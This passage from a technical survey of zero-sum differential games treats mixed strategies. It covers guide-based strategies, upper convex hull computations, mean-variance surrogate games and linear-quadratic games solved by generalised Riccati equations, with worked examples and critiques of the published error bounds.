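Krasovskii and Subbotin's solution is a guide, a simulated system that the player runs alongside the real one. Under the general definition in *Universal Nash Equilibrium Strategies for Differential Games* (2013), a player needs a starting value for the guide, a rule for updating it from the observed state, and a rule for choosing an action based on the time, the state and the guide. The guide can have a different number of components from the real system. Gomoyunov (2019) uses this freedom in *Solution to Zero-Sum Differential Game with Fractional Dynamics via Approximations*, where the real system's motion depends on its whole past and the guide is a simpler system that approximates it. The Isaacs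 condition holds in that setting.

Kornev and Lukoyanov (2014), in *On Numerical Solution of Differential Games in Classes of Mixed Strategies*, use guides for games that need not satisfy the condition. Their systems are linear in the state,

x' = A(t)x + f(t,u,v),

and each player has finitely many actions. The guide y follows the averaged equation

y' = A(t)y + f̄(t,μ*,ν*),

in which player 1 chooses both distributions. The averaged game satisfies the Isaacs condition, so player 1 can choose μ* by extremal aiming, as though the distributions were ordinary actions. This keeps the guide's payoff close to the value whatever ν* is.

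Player 1 can therefore use ν* for another purpose, which is to keep the guide close to the real system. At each grid time, player 1 solves the one-shot game

min_μ max_ν (x − y)·f̄(t,μ,ν).

Player 1 draws the real action from the minimising distribution μ, which pulls x towards y. The maximising distribution serves as ν* and pulls y towards x. The squared distance between x and y, averaged over player 1's draw, then satisfies the same kind of inequality as D² in extremal aiming, so its expected value is at most of order δ. Kornev and Lukoyanov state that, for any small distance and any probability below 1, the two systems stay within that distance throughout the game with at least that probability if they start close enough together and the time step is short enough.

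The result requires player 2's actions during each interval to be independent of player 1's current draw, so it does not cover the faster opponent described earlier.

In the game x' = uv with payoff |x(T)| and x(0) = 1, the guide y starts at 1 and stays there because player 1 uses a fair coin for μ*. Player 1 also tosses a fair coin for the real action whenever x differs from y. When x = y, every distribution solves the one-shot game, but the choice still affects the payoff slightly. If player 1 always plays u = 1 in that case, player 2 can push the state to the right each time it returns to 1. With δ = 0.01, this raises the expected payoff from about 1 to about 1.08. Player 1 can avoid this increase by also tossing a fair coin when x = y.

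Kornev and Lukoyanov's guarantee applies to the payoff in a single play, not to the average payoff. A strategy is (ζ,β)-optimal for player 1 if the payoff exceeds the value by at most ζ with probability at least β, whatever player 2 does. Meeting this guarantee can require many more draws than meeting one about the average. If player 1 always tosses a fair coin in the example above, the average payoff is almost exactly 1 even with a hundred draws. But to keep the payoff below 1.05 with 95 per cent probability, player 1 needs about 1,100 draws. The guide describes the average motion but not this spread, whereas the surrogate game in the next section also tracks the variance.

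### Computing the value from upper convex hulls

To steer the guide, player 1 needs the value of the averaged game. Kornev and Lukoyanov compute it without a grid of states. Their method requires linear dynamics and a payoff that is a norm of the distances from given targets at given times. The simplest case is the payoff |x(T)|, which one can write as

|x(T)| = max m·x(T), with the maximum over all vectors m of length at most 1.

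Each m is a direction in which player 2 might try to push the final state. The method works backwards in time with a function φₖ(m) of these directions, starting from φ_N(m) = 0. Let Ψ(t) be the matrix that carries a state from time t to time T when the players have no influence. For each interval, the method computes

ψₖ(m) = φₖ₊₁(m) + ∫ max_ν min_μ m·Ψ(t)f̄(t,μ,ν) dt, with the integral from tₖ to tₖ₊₁.

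The integrand is the value of a matrix game, which the program solves for each m. The method then replaces ψₖ by its upper convex hull φₖ, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below ψₖ. The approximate value at time tₖ is

eₖ(x) = max_m [ m·Ψ(tₖ)x + φₖ(m) ].

A small example shows why the hull is necessary. Suppose x' = u during the first unit of time and x' = v during the second. Each control is −1 or 1, and the state starts at 0. Player 1 can keep the state near 0 during the first unit by switching u between −1 and 1. Player 2 then pushes it to a distance of 1 from 0, so the value is 1.

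In the recursion, each interval in the second half adds δ|m| to the function. The upper convex hull of δ|m| between −1 and 1 is the constant δ, so the second half contributes 1 in total. The first half then subtracts |m|, which gives φ₀(m) = 1 − |m| and the correct value of 1 at m = 0. Without the hulls, the two halves would cancel and the computed value would be 0, as if player 1 could offset a push whose direction player 2 hasn't chosen yet.

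If the payoff also depends on the state at earlier times, the method adds new directions whenever it passes one of those times. The norm must have a nested form, so that the method can combine the deviation at one time with a single number that represents all later deviations. Sums of distances and square roots of sums of squares both have this form. With such a norm, the vector m has only as many components as the state, even if the payoff depends on the state at many different times.

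Player 1 also uses the same functions to aim the guide. Player 1 finds the m that maximises the expression for eₖ(y) minus a small penalty that increases with the length of m. The penalty is another form of smoothing, equivalent to aiming at the best point in a small region around y. Player 1 then uses the maximising m in place of the gradient and chooses the distribution μ* that is optimal in the matrix game for that m. Kornev and Lukoyanov prove that the computed value approaches the true one and that the strategies become (ζ,β)-optimal as the time step and the penalty shrink, but they do not give a convergence rate.

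Their numerical examples both use the system

x'' = 4u/(1 + e^(8(t − 2))) + (u + v)²/2 + 2v/(1 + e^(8(3 − t))),

with controls −1 and 1, starting at rest at 0 and ending at time 4. Player 1 has a strong direct influence until about time 2, and player 2 has one after about time 3. The middle term is 2 when the controls match and 0 when they differ, so it makes the players play matching pennies. One example measures the payoff by √(x(1)² + x(4)²), and the other adds up the distances of x(1) from 0, x(2) from 0.5 and x(4) from 0. The time step is 0.001, so each game has 4,000 intervals.

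| | Square-root payoff | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | 0.3553 | 1.050 |
| Both players use the computed strategies | 0.3559 | 1.066 |
| Player 1 uses the computed strategy, player 2 acts at random | 0.0242 | 0.585 |
| Player 2 uses the computed strategy, player 1 acts at random | 8.2897 | 10.799 |

When both players use the computed strategies, the payoffs are within 2 per cent of the computed values. The other two rows are weaker evidence because the opponent is random, and none of the simulations measures the strategy gap.

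The method avoids a grid of states, but it still needs a grid of directions. The software described in *Numerical methods for solving differential games with nonterminal payoff*, a paper that treats games with and without the Isaacs condition, divides the set of directions into pixels, stores each function as a table and approximates the upper convex hull with finitely many planes that lie above the function. With pixels of width 0.01, a square with sides of length 2 contains 40,000 pixels, and a four-dimensional cube with the same side length contains 1.6 billion.

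A four-dimensional example in Lukoyanov and Gomoyunov (2019), *Differential Games on Minmax of the Positional Quality Index*, shows how long the computation can take. Player 1 pushes an object across a plane in one of four directions, and player 2 sees the direction and can rotate the push by up to 0.5 radians. Neither player randomises. Player 1 wants the object to be close to one point at time 1 and close to another at time 2. With a time step of 0.01, the computation took about 17.5 hours on two 18-core processors. The computed value was 0.522, and the payoff in a simulation with both computed strategies was 0.54. Once the program has computed the hulls, it can simulate the game in real time.

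## Can the game be replaced by one played in means and variances?

A guide follows the average motion of the real system, so it leaves out the spread that random actions cause. Xu and colleagues keep the spread by replacing the whole game with a surrogate game, in which noise represents the players' random draws. Its players choose the means and variances of their actions and do not need to randomise.

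To see how much noise the surrogate needs, take x' = v. Suppose player 2 draws v from a distribution with mean b and variance s and holds it for a time δ. The state then moves by vδ, which has mean bδ and variance sδ². A Brownian motion W multiplied by a constant σ has variance σ²δ after the same time. The two variances agree if σ² = δs, so the surrogate is

dx = b dt + √(δs) dW.

The factor √δ makes the noise weaker as the players draw more often. At δ = 0 the noise disappears and only the average motion is left, as in the Law of Large Numbers game of Fleming and Hernández–Hernández.

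The idea comes from research on stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small steps in partly random directions. Researchers study it by replacing the steps with a diffusion, a continuous process driven by Brownian motion. A game is harder to treat this way because the players change their distributions during play and the surrogate has to reproduce the expected cost as well as the state.

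### The surrogate of the running example

In x' = uv, let a and b be the means of the two players' coins, which land on −1 or 1. The product uv has mean ab. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − a²b², and the surrogate is

dx = ab dt + √(δ(1 − a²b²)) dW.

If both means are zero, this becomes dx = √δ dW. The expected value of x(T)² is then x(0)² + δT, which equals the mixed value that backward induction gave on the grid.

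It remains to check that zero means are optimal in the surrogate. Writing V_x and V_xx for the first and second derivatives of V in x, the surrogate's HJI equation is

∂V/∂t + min_a max_b [ ab V_x + ½δ(1 − a²b²) V_xx ] = 0, with V(T,x) = x².

If player 1 sets a = 0 or player 2 sets b = 0, the bracket equals ½δV_xx whatever the other player does, so a = b = 0 is a saddle point at every state. The equation then reduces to ∂V/∂t + ½δV_xx = 0. Its solution, x² + δ(T − t), includes the surplus that is missing from the limiting equation of Buckdahn and colleagues.

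The surrogate also gives each player's strategy, which is to toss a fair coin between −1 and 1 at every grid time, because that is the only distribution on those two values with mean 0. Within the surrogate, neither player loses anything by announcing a mean of 0, because the noise replaces the secret draw.

### The five steps

Version 2 of Xu and colleagues' preprint sets out the method in general and then applies it to control-affine dynamics, in which the actions enter linearly:

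x' = f(x) + G₁(x)u + G₂(x)v.

The running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀR₁u − vᵀR₂v and the terminal cost is xᵀQ_T x, so both players pay for large actions.

**Step 1 is to design the surrogate.** Write Γ₁ and Γ₂ for the means of the players' actions, Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariance matrices, and Λ₁ and Λ₂ for matrices with ΛᵢΛᵢᵀ = Σᵢ. The state of the surrogate follows

dx = (f + G₁Γ₁ + G₂Γ₂) dt + √δ (G₁Λ₁ dW₁ + G₂Λ₂ dW₂).

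The expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance. The running cost therefore becomes

xᵀQx + Γ₁ᵀR₁Γ₁ + tr(R₁Σ₁) − Γ₂ᵀR₂Γ₂ − tr(R₂Σ₂),

and a player who adds variance pays for it.

**Step 2 is to prove that the surrogate is close to the original game.** A mapping φ₁ turns each mixed strategy of player 1 into the surrogate strategy with the same means and covariances, and φ₂ does this for player 2. Take any pair of mixed strategies and the corresponding pair in the surrogate, and let x and x̃ be the resulting states. The surrogate is a weak approximation of order n if, at every grid time tₖ,

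|E ψ(x(tₖ)) − E ψ(x̃(tₖ))| ≤ Cδⁿ

for every function ψ that has n + 1 continuous derivatives and, like those derivatives, grows no faster than a polynomial. The constant C may depend on ψ but not on δ. The expected costs up to each grid time must also agree to order δⁿ. The two paths themselves can look quite different, since this condition compares only averages.

**Step 3 is to solve the surrogate game.** Its players may change their means and covariances at any moment, which leads to an ordinary HJI equation. The commitment interval appears in that equation as the strength of the noise. Ṽ denotes the game's value, and α̃* and β̃* denote the optimal strategies.

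**Step 4 is to turn the solution into mixed strategies.** At each grid time, player 1 works out the mean and covariance that α̃* prescribes, picks a distribution that has them, draws an action and holds it. For a single number with mean a and variance s, a fair coin between a − √s and a + √s will do. The resulting strategy α^d satisfies

φ₁(α^d) = Z[α̃*],

where Z is the zero-order hold, which keeps the mean and covariance constant until the next grid time. Player 2 constructs β^d in the same way. Many distributions share a mean and covariance, so this step leaves the players some choice. It can also be impossible if the actions are bounded. A number between −1 and 1 with mean 0.9 has a variance of at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the surrogate must not let a player ask for more.

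**Step 5 is to bound the errors.** Let V be the mixed value of the original game on the grid, α* and β* its optimal strategies, and J and J̃ the expected payoffs in the two games. The strategy α̃* may change continuously, but player 1 can only use the held version. Against player 2's optimal strategy, this changes the surrogate's payoff by

ε₁ = |J̃(α̃*, φ₂(β*)) − J̃(Z[α̃*], φ₂(β*))|.

The value error then follows from a chain of inequalities:

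V ≤ J(α^d, β*) ≤ J̃(Z[α̃*], φ₂(β*)) + Cδⁿ ≤ J̃(α̃*, φ₂(β*)) + ε₁ + Cδⁿ ≤ Ṽ + ε₁ + Cδⁿ.

The first step holds because β* guarantees player 2 at least V, and the last because α̃* keeps the surrogate's payoff down to Ṽ. The middle steps use the weak approximation and the definition of ε₁. If ε₂ is the same quantity with the players exchanged, the argument also runs the other way, and

|V − Ṽ| ≤ max{ε₁, ε₂} + Cδⁿ.

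For the strategies, version 2 bounds the difference between J(α^d, β^d) and V, which Xu and colleagues call a suboptimality gap. The bound involves ε₃, the change in the surrogate's payoff when both players hold their optimal strategies. The suboptimality gap is not the strategy gap, because it is measured without letting either player switch to a better reply. The designed pair could give exactly the value even if one of its strategies were as exploitable as "always play u = 1" in the running example.

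A revision from 2026 closes this hole. As Xu and colleagues describe it in their paper on linear-quadratic games, its bound covers worst-case replies and needs two more terms. One is ε₅, the effect of holding player 1's surrogate strategy when player 2 gives the best reply to the held version. The other is ε₄, the same effect for player 2's strategy. What a player can gain by deviating from the designed pair is then at most

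max{ε₄, ε₅} + ε₃ + a term of order δ.

The same reasoning bounds the strategy gap directly. Whatever player 2 does, α^d keeps the payoff below Ṽ + ε₅ + Cδⁿ, and V is at least Ṽ − ε₂ − Cδⁿ, so player 1's strategy gap is at most ε₂ + ε₅ + 2Cδⁿ. In the running example, the optimal means are zero at all times, so holding them changes nothing and all five ε terms are zero.

### How closely the surrogate follows the game

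If the dynamics are linear, the surrogate is a weak approximation of order 2. Xu and colleagues prove this by comparing the two games over a single interval. The means agree exactly, the variances differ by order δ⁴, and the third moments differ by order δ³. There are T/δ intervals, so the largest of these errors adds up to order δ². For example, if x' = x + v, where v has variance 1, and δ = 0.1, the variance of the state after one interval is about 0.01106 in the original game and 0.01107 in the surrogate.

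The printed proof also gives the error in the running cost as order δ⁵ per interval, which is too small. The variances in the original and the surrogate match only at the end of each interval. For x' = v, with v set to −1 or 1 by a fair coin, the variance at a time r into the first interval is r² in the original but δr in the surrogate. If the running cost is x², the expected costs differ by δ³/6 per interval. With x(0) = 0, T = 1 and δ = 0.1, the expected cost is 0.0483 in the original and 0.05 in the surrogate. The theorem still holds, because errors of order δ³ per interval add up to order δ².

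With nonlinear dynamics the accuracy can drop to order δ. An example is x' = xv with x(0) = 1, where v is again −1 or 1 with equal probability. Holding v for a time δ multiplies the state by e^δ or e^(−δ), and these factors average slightly more than 1. In the surrogate dx = √δ x dW, the mean stays at 1.

| δ | Mean of x(1) in the original | Mean of x(1) in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0512 | 1 |
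| 0.01 | 1.0050 | 1 |

The error arises because a held action continues to affect the state after the state has begun to move. While v = 1, the state and its speed both grow, whereas the surrogate's noise at each instant is independent of what came before. Adding a drift of δx/2 to the surrogate would remove most of the error, giving a mean of 1.0513 at δ = 0.1.

### What the mean and variance leave out

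The definition of weak approximation covers only smooth payoffs, but the running example, started at x(0) = 0 with T = 1, shows how large the error can be when the payoff has a kink or a jump. For any terminal payoff, each stage game is matching pennies with some pair of stakes, so fair coins are optimal in the original game. They are also optimal in the surrogate, by the saddle-point argument above, so only the values can differ.

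| Payoff at time 1 | δ | Mixed value | Value of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| distance \|x\| | 0.1 | 0.2461 | 0.2523 |
| distance \|x\| | 0.01 | 0.0796 | 0.0798 |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.5 |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.460 | 0.5 |

The error for the payoff with a kink shrinks like δ^(3/2). The error for the payoff with a jump shrinks only like √δ, because the random walk often ends exactly at 0 and the diffusion almost never does. A pursuer who wins by being within a fixed distance of the evader at the final time has a payoff with a jump.

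The shape of a distribution can matter even if the payoff is smooth. In the earlier example x' = v, with x(0) = 0, T = 1 and δ = 0.01, player 2 could play −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, or play −100 or 100 with probability 0.00005 each and 0 otherwise. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Average of x(1)² | Average of \|x(1)\| | Average of x(1)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.01 | 0.0798 | 0.0003 |
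| Fair coin | 0.01 | 0.0796 | 0.0003 |
| Rare large actions | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0103 |

The two strategies are identical in the surrogate, yet the average distance differs by a factor of eight and the average fourth power by a factor of more than thirty. This discrepancy shrinks with δ for any fixed distribution with finite moments. But if actions are unbounded, an opponent can make them larger and rarer as δ shrinks, so no single constant C covers every strategy, and a worst-case bound needs one. Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost avoid the problem, because the expected cost then depends only on means and variances. Bounded actions also avoid it, because they limit all the moments.

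If the actions enter the dynamics nonlinearly, their means and variances may not determine the drift, however short the intervals are. Suppose x' = v³ and player 2 chooses v = −1 or v = 1 with equal probability. The average velocity is then 0. If player 2 instead chooses 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5, v still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the average velocity is 1.5. A surrogate for this game would also have to include the third moment of v in its drift.

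### Solving the surrogate and holding its strategy

The surrogate replaces a choice among infinitely many distributions with a choice of a few numbers, but someone still has to solve its HJI equation. For a control-affine game with one-dimensional state and actions, write a and b for the players' means and s₁ and s₂ for their variances. The equation is

∂V/∂t + min max [ V_x (f + G₁a + G₂b) + ½δV_xx (G₁²s₁ + G₂²s₂) + Qx² + R₁(a² + s₁) − R₂(b² + s₂) ] = 0,

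where player 1 chooses a and s₁ and player 2 chooses b and s₂. No term contains choices of both players, so the order of the minimum and maximum does not matter. The best means are a = −G₁V_x/(2R₁) and b = G₂V_x/(2R₂).

Player 2's variance contributes s₂(½δG₂²V_xx − R₂), so player 2 uses as much variance as the rules allow where V_xx exceeds 2R₂/(δG₂²), and none where it is smaller. With G₂ = 1, R₂ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is V_xx = 1. Spreading out the state helps player 2 only if the value function V curves upwards enough to outweigh the penalty on the actions. The threshold rises without limit as δ shrinks, so if V_xx stays bounded, player 2 stops randomising once δ is small enough. Player 1 never randomises where V curves upwards.

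These formulas replace the linear program at each grid state, but they still require the grid. The rule for the variances also depends on second derivatives, which are even harder to approximate than gradients. For example, the earlier disturbance 0.001·sin(5000x) changes the second derivative by up to 25,000.

Version 2 derives rates from its error bounds by assuming that holding the surrogate's strategies between grid times adds little error. If ε₁ and ε₂ are of order δ^(m₁), the value error is of order δ^(min(n, m₁)). If, in addition, ε₃ is of order δ^(m₂), the difference between J(α^d, β^d) and V is of order δ^(min(n, m₁, m₂)). These conditions, which Xu and colleagues call mild, can fail because of the rule for the variances. Player 2's variance can jump from zero to its maximum when V_xx crosses the threshold, and a player who holds the old variance until the next grid time reacts late.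 In the linear-quadratic case, such jumps reduce the guaranteed rate to √δ, although the surrogate itself is accurate to order δ².

A smooth strategy can also fail at a particular δ. Suppose player 1's strategy from the surrogate game is to use the mean a = −30x in x' = u. The state decays towards 0 if player 1 adjusts the mean continuously, but if player 1 holds it for δ = 0.1, each interval multiplies the state by 1 − 3 = −2, and after ten intervals the state is 1,024 times as large as at the start. The holding error is still of order δ, so the condition holds with an exponent of 1, but this describes only the behaviour at much smaller δ. Xu and colleagues note that their orders of accuracy are valid in the limit of short intervals. This weakens the method's main attraction, which is that it keeps δ at the value set by the hardware. For a given δ, a player still has to find the constants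 or compute the opponent's best reply.

### From linear games to bounded controls

The first preprint on the method, *Optimal Mixed Strategies to the Zero-sum Linear Differential Game*, treats linear dynamics and approximates both state and payoff to order δ². Its abstract describes optimal mixed strategies for linear-quadratic games as already solved, but the 2026 paper on those games still calls their analytic solution an open problem. A conference paper followed in December 2023, and version 2 of the preprint extended the method to control-affine dynamics. The 2026 revision has a new title, *Near-optimal mixed strategy for zero-sum differential games*, and uses a different kind of surrogate.

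| | 2023 conference paper | Version 2 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | linear | control-affine | bounded, may be nonlinear |
| Actions | unbounded | unbounded, with capped variance | from a compact set |
| Costs | polynomial growth | quadratic | bounded |
| Method for the surrogate | matching moments | matching moments | discretising the control space |
| Gives strategies? | no | yes | yes |
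| Bound on the strategies | none | payoff when both players use them | worst-case replies |

In the conference paper, the players also choose their controls without observing the state during play, so the paper would not have given a feedback strategy anyway.

Version 2 proves that the game has a value on a fixed grid if the strategies that satisfy the constraints form a convex set. It is doubtful that its own cap on the variance meets this condition. "Always play 10" and "always play −10" both have variance 0, but an even mixture has variance 100. A cap on the variance can therefore rule out mixtures of permitted distributions, but the minimax theorem needs those mixtures to be permitted. The linear-quadratic paper instead limits the average squared size of the action, and any mixture of two distributions that meet this limit also meets it.

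The control-affine games of version 2 also exclude the most basic reason to randomise, which is failure of the Isaacs condition. Their dynamics and costs are separable, so the condition holds, and the players randomise only because they have to hold their actions. The running example x' = uv is not in this class. With finitely many actions, a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, and one can compute the mean and variance of the velocity from it for any dynamics, as we did for x' = uv at the start of this section.

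With this generality, the payoff of the surrogate's instantaneous game is no longer linear in each player's probabilities, because the variance of the velocity contains the square of its mean. The minimax theorem therefore does not guarantee that the surrogate has a value in pure strategies. A saddle point still exists for x' = uv, but in general its existence has to be checked. The five-step method in version 2 assumes a surrogate designed to have a value.

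Replacing a continuous range of actions with a finite list adds an error. In x' = (u − v)² with payoff x(T), the optimal speed is 1, which player 1 achieves by always playing u = 0. If both players may use only −1 and 1, the game becomes matching pennies and the speed rises to 2. With ten evenly spaced actions from −1 to 1, player 1 does best by tossing a fair coin between the two closest to zero, −1/9 and 1/9, and the speed is 1 + 1/81, or about 1.012. An eleventh action at zero would remove the error in this game, but each extra action adds another probability to choose at every grid state. Xu and colleagues give this reliance on discretisation as their reason for returning to means and covariances in the linear-quadratic case.

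## What does the linear-quadratic case give in closed form?

A linear-quadratic game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs:

x' = Ax + B₁u + B₂v,

J = E[ ∫₀ᵀ (xᵀQx + uᵀR₁u − vᵀR₂v) dt + x(T)ᵀQ_T x(T) ].

The costs have the same form as in the control-affine games of the previous section. The matrices Q, Q_T, R₁ and R₂ are positive definite, and the actions are unbounded. Engineers use such games for missile guidance and pursuit, partly because they can find the optimal pure strategies without a grid of states. Xu and colleagues look for mixed strategies that are just as easy to compute.

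### The classical solution in pure strategies

Suppose the value has the form V(t,x) = xᵀP(t)x for a symmetric matrix P(t). Its gradient is 2Px, so the players' actions enter the instantaneous payoff through

2xᵀPB₁u + uᵀR₁u and 2xᵀPB₂v − vᵀR₂v.

Player 1 minimises the first expression with u = −R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀPx, and player 2 maximises the second with v = R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀPx. Putting both back into the HJI equation gives the Riccati equation

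−P' = AᵀP + PA + Q − PB₁R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀP + PB₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀP, with P(T) = Q_T.

This is an ordinary differential equation, which a computer can solve backwards from the final time. In four dimensions P has ten distinct entries, so a player stores ten numbers per grid time instead of the value at 6.25 million grid states.

The Riccati equation may have no solution over the whole game. For example, if x' = u + v and the payoff is x(T)² plus the integral of r₁u² − r₂v², the equation is −P' = P²(1/r₂ − 1/r₁). With r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.05, its solution is P = 1/(1 − 10(T − t)), which becomes infinite 0.1 units of time before the end, so the formula gives no value for a longer game.

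If r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, the two terms cancel and P = 1 at all times, however long the game lasts. The players use u = −10x and v = 10x, the state never moves, and the value is x². But this solution relies on player 1 being able to react. The result can change if the players use open-loop controls, which fix their entire control paths at the start. If player 1 commits first, player 2 can reply with a very large constant v. This adds about v²T² to the terminal cost, while player 2's control penalty is only 0.1v²T, so the upper value is infinite for T > 0.1. If player 2 commits first, the value is still x².

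Zhang, Deng and Xi also give an example of a game with a lower value but no upper value, in *On the Value of Two-person Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Differential Games*. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2020) shows that, in games without noise, the Riccati equation has a unique solution if both open-loop values are finite from every starting point. The example above shows that the converse is false.

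### One interval of held actions

Players who hold their actions for a time δ are playing a short open-loop game in each interval. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, a game of one interval has

x₁ = x + δ(u + v) and payoff x₁² + δ(0.1u² − 0.1v²).

The coefficient of v² is δ(δ − 0.1). If δ is below 0.1, the payoff is concave in v, and the classical strategies u = −10x and v = 10x are still optimal. If δ is above 0.1, the payoff is convex in v, so player 2 prefers a random mixture of two actions to the action halfway between them.

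Player 2 would now like to use arbitrarily large actions, so the game needs a limit. Let the mean of v² be at most c, and take x = 1 and δ = 0.2. If b is the mean of v and m is the mean of v², the expected payoff is

1 + 0.4u + 0.06u² + (0.4 + 0.08u)b + 0.02m.

Player 2 sets m = c, because the payoff increases with m. Player 1 chooses u = −5, which makes the coefficient of b zero, so player 2 gains nothing by shifting the mean. Player 2 chooses b = 2.5, because u = −5 is player 1's best response to that mean. The value is 0.5 + 0.02c. The variance of v is c − 6.25, so this solution requires c to be at least 6.25. With a smaller c, player 2 plays √c every time. Player 1 never randomises, because the payoff is convex in u.

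For c = 25 the value is 1, and player 2 can achieve it by choosing v = −1.83 or v = 6.83 with equal probability. The best predictable action is v = 5, but player 1 would answer it with u = −6.67, giving a payoff of only 0.83.

### The generalised Riccati equation

In their May 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues limit the energy of each player's action in proportion to the square of the state's distance from zero:

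E‖u‖² ≤ γ₁²‖x‖² and E‖v‖² ≤ γ₂²‖x‖².

Xu and colleagues justify the limit by noting that the control effort in linear feedback systems grows with the state. The limit also means that both players must play 0 when x = 0. In the earlier example x' = u + v with controls −1 and 1, the players had to randomise only near x = 0, where this limit allows the narrowest range of controls.

In the surrogate game, the players choose means Γ₁ and Γ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. With V = xᵀPx, player 2 maximises

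2xᵀPB₂Γ₂ − Γ₂ᵀR₂Γ₂ + tr[(δB₂ᵀPB₂ − R₂)Σ₂]

subject to ‖Γ₂‖² + tr Σ₂ ≤ γ₂²‖x‖². The matrix δB₂ᵀPB₂ − R₂ takes the place of the threshold on V_xx in the previous section and decides whether player 2 randomises. Let λ₂ be its largest eigenvalue, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative, and let e be the corresponding eigenvector of length 1.

If λ₂ = 0, variance brings no gain, and player 2 uses the classical strategy. If λ₂ is positive, each unit of energy that player 2 spends on variance in the direction e earns λ₂. Player 2 therefore uses all the available energy, and each unit spent on the mean has an extra cost of λ₂, the gain it would have earned as variance. The optimal choices are

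Γ₂ = K₂x, with K₂ = (R₂ + λ₂I)⁻¹B₂ᵀP,

Σ₂ = (γ₂²‖x‖² − ‖K₂x‖²) eeᵀ if λ₂ > 0, and Σ₂ = 0 otherwise.

Player 1 uses Γ₁ = −R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀPx and Σ₁ = 0, because variance would only add to the cost. Substituting these choices gives the generalised Riccati equation

−P' = AᵀP + PA + Q − PB₁R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀP + PB₂(R₂ + λ₂I)⁻¹B₂ᵀP + λ₂γ₂²I.

As λ₂ grows, the factor (R₂ + λ₂I)⁻¹ shrinks, and player 2 uses a smaller mean than the classical formula would give for the same P. Xu and colleagues are therefore only partly right that player 2 gives priority to the mean and puts leftover energy into variance.

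Solving such an equation does not by itself prove that the strategies are optimal. Sun and Yong (2014), in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, study games in which the controls also affect the noise, as they do in the surrogate. They show that a Riccati equation can have a solution when the game has no saddle point in feedback strategies. Xu and colleagues add a capacity condition, which requires the optimal means to stay within the energy limits:

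‖R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀPx‖ ≤ γ₁‖x‖ and ‖K₂x‖ ≤ γ₂‖x‖ for every state and time.

If this fails, the value is in general no longer quadratic and the formulas do not apply.

The algorithm has three phases:

1. **Before the game**, it solves the generalised Riccati equation and checks the capacity condition. If the condition fails, it solves the surrogate's HJI equation on a grid of states instead.
2. **At each grid time**, it computes the means and covariances from the observed state. With the closed form, this takes a few matrix multiplications. The fallback takes the first and second derivatives of the value on the grid and solves a small optimisation problem for each player.
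3. **During the interval**, each player holds an action drawn from a normal distribution with the computed mean and covariance.

The closed form does not require the normal distribution. A coin toss between two actions, with the same mean and covariance as the normal distribution, would give the same expected cost and also keep the actions bounded.

### What the error bounds cover

Xu and colleagues prove error bounds of two different orders.

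| Comparison | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of the same strategies in the original and the surrogate | δ² |
| Value of the original and value of the surrogate | √δ |
| What either player can gain by deviating from the designed strategies | √δ |

Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 divides δ² by 10,000 but √δ by only 10. The δ² result compares strategies held between grid times in both games, while the √δ error comes from holding the surrogate's solution between those times.

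In the notation of the previous section, ε₁ and ε₅ are of order δ, because player 1's strategy is a smooth function of the state. The other three terms involve player 2's variance, which can jump when λ₂ becomes positive. In the proof, the held and continuous variances may differ by a fixed amount throughout the game. The surrogate's noise carries a factor √δ, so the resulting error in the state is of order √δ. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because whether λ₂ is positive depends only on P(t), and the proof already uses that the variance jumps only finitely many times. If only the intervals containing a jump contributed a fixed difference, the error would be of order δ.

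Moreover, these bounds describe what happens as δ tends to zero. If the classical P stays finite, player 2 stops randomising once δ is small enough, and the designed strategies are then the classical pure ones, held constant between grid times. Xu and colleagues point out that their equation reduces to the classical one in this limit. The variance then has no jumps, so the √δ terms that those jumps cause are no longer needed. The theorem therefore gives little information about how well the formulas work when the interval is long enough for player 2 to randomise.

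The capacity condition leads to the same conclusion. From the definition of e it follows that K₂B₂e = e/δ whenever player 2 randomises. The condition then requires

δ ≥ 1/(γ₂‖B₂e‖).

For a fixed energy limit, the closed form with randomising is available only if the intervals are long enough, so it cannot be followed as δ goes to 0.

The bounds also assume that the original game has optimal strategies whose means and covariances are Lipschitz functions. Xu and colleagues call this a "pragmatic working hypothesis" because the variance in their own solution can jump.

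The proof that the original game has a value raises another difficulty, because it uses a minimax theorem that requires the expected payoff to depend continuously on each player's distribution. A limit on energy does not ensure this. For example, player 2 could take rare large actions, as in the previous section, by playing k or −k with probability 1/(2k²) each, and 0 otherwise. As k grows, the mean of v² stays at 1, but the distribution approaches "always play 0", for which the mean is 0. When player 2 benefits from variance, the payoff therefore drops suddenly in the limit.

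The proof can be repaired at any grid time where the value at the next grid time is quadratic. The payoff then depends only on the means of the actions and of their squares and products. These means range over a closed, bounded and convex set, so the minimax theorem applies to them directly. This repair does not work if the energy limit restricts the means and the value is not quadratic.

### Comparing the surrogate with the exact game

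The same fact makes it possible to solve a linear-quadratic game on its grid without a surrogate. Return to x' = u + v with r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, and let the mean of v² be at most γ₂²x². Suppose the value at the next grid time is px². If δp ≤ 0.1 and the limits allow the classical actions, the value one interval earlier is also px². If δp > 0.1, the calculation for one interval gives

u = −x/δ, mean of v = 0.1x/(δ²p),

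and the coefficient p changes to

0.1/δ + (δγ₂)²(p − 0.1/δ).

This holds as long as the mean of v fits within the energy limit. For δ = 0.2, p = 1 and γ₂ = 5, it gives the value of 1 found above for c = 25.

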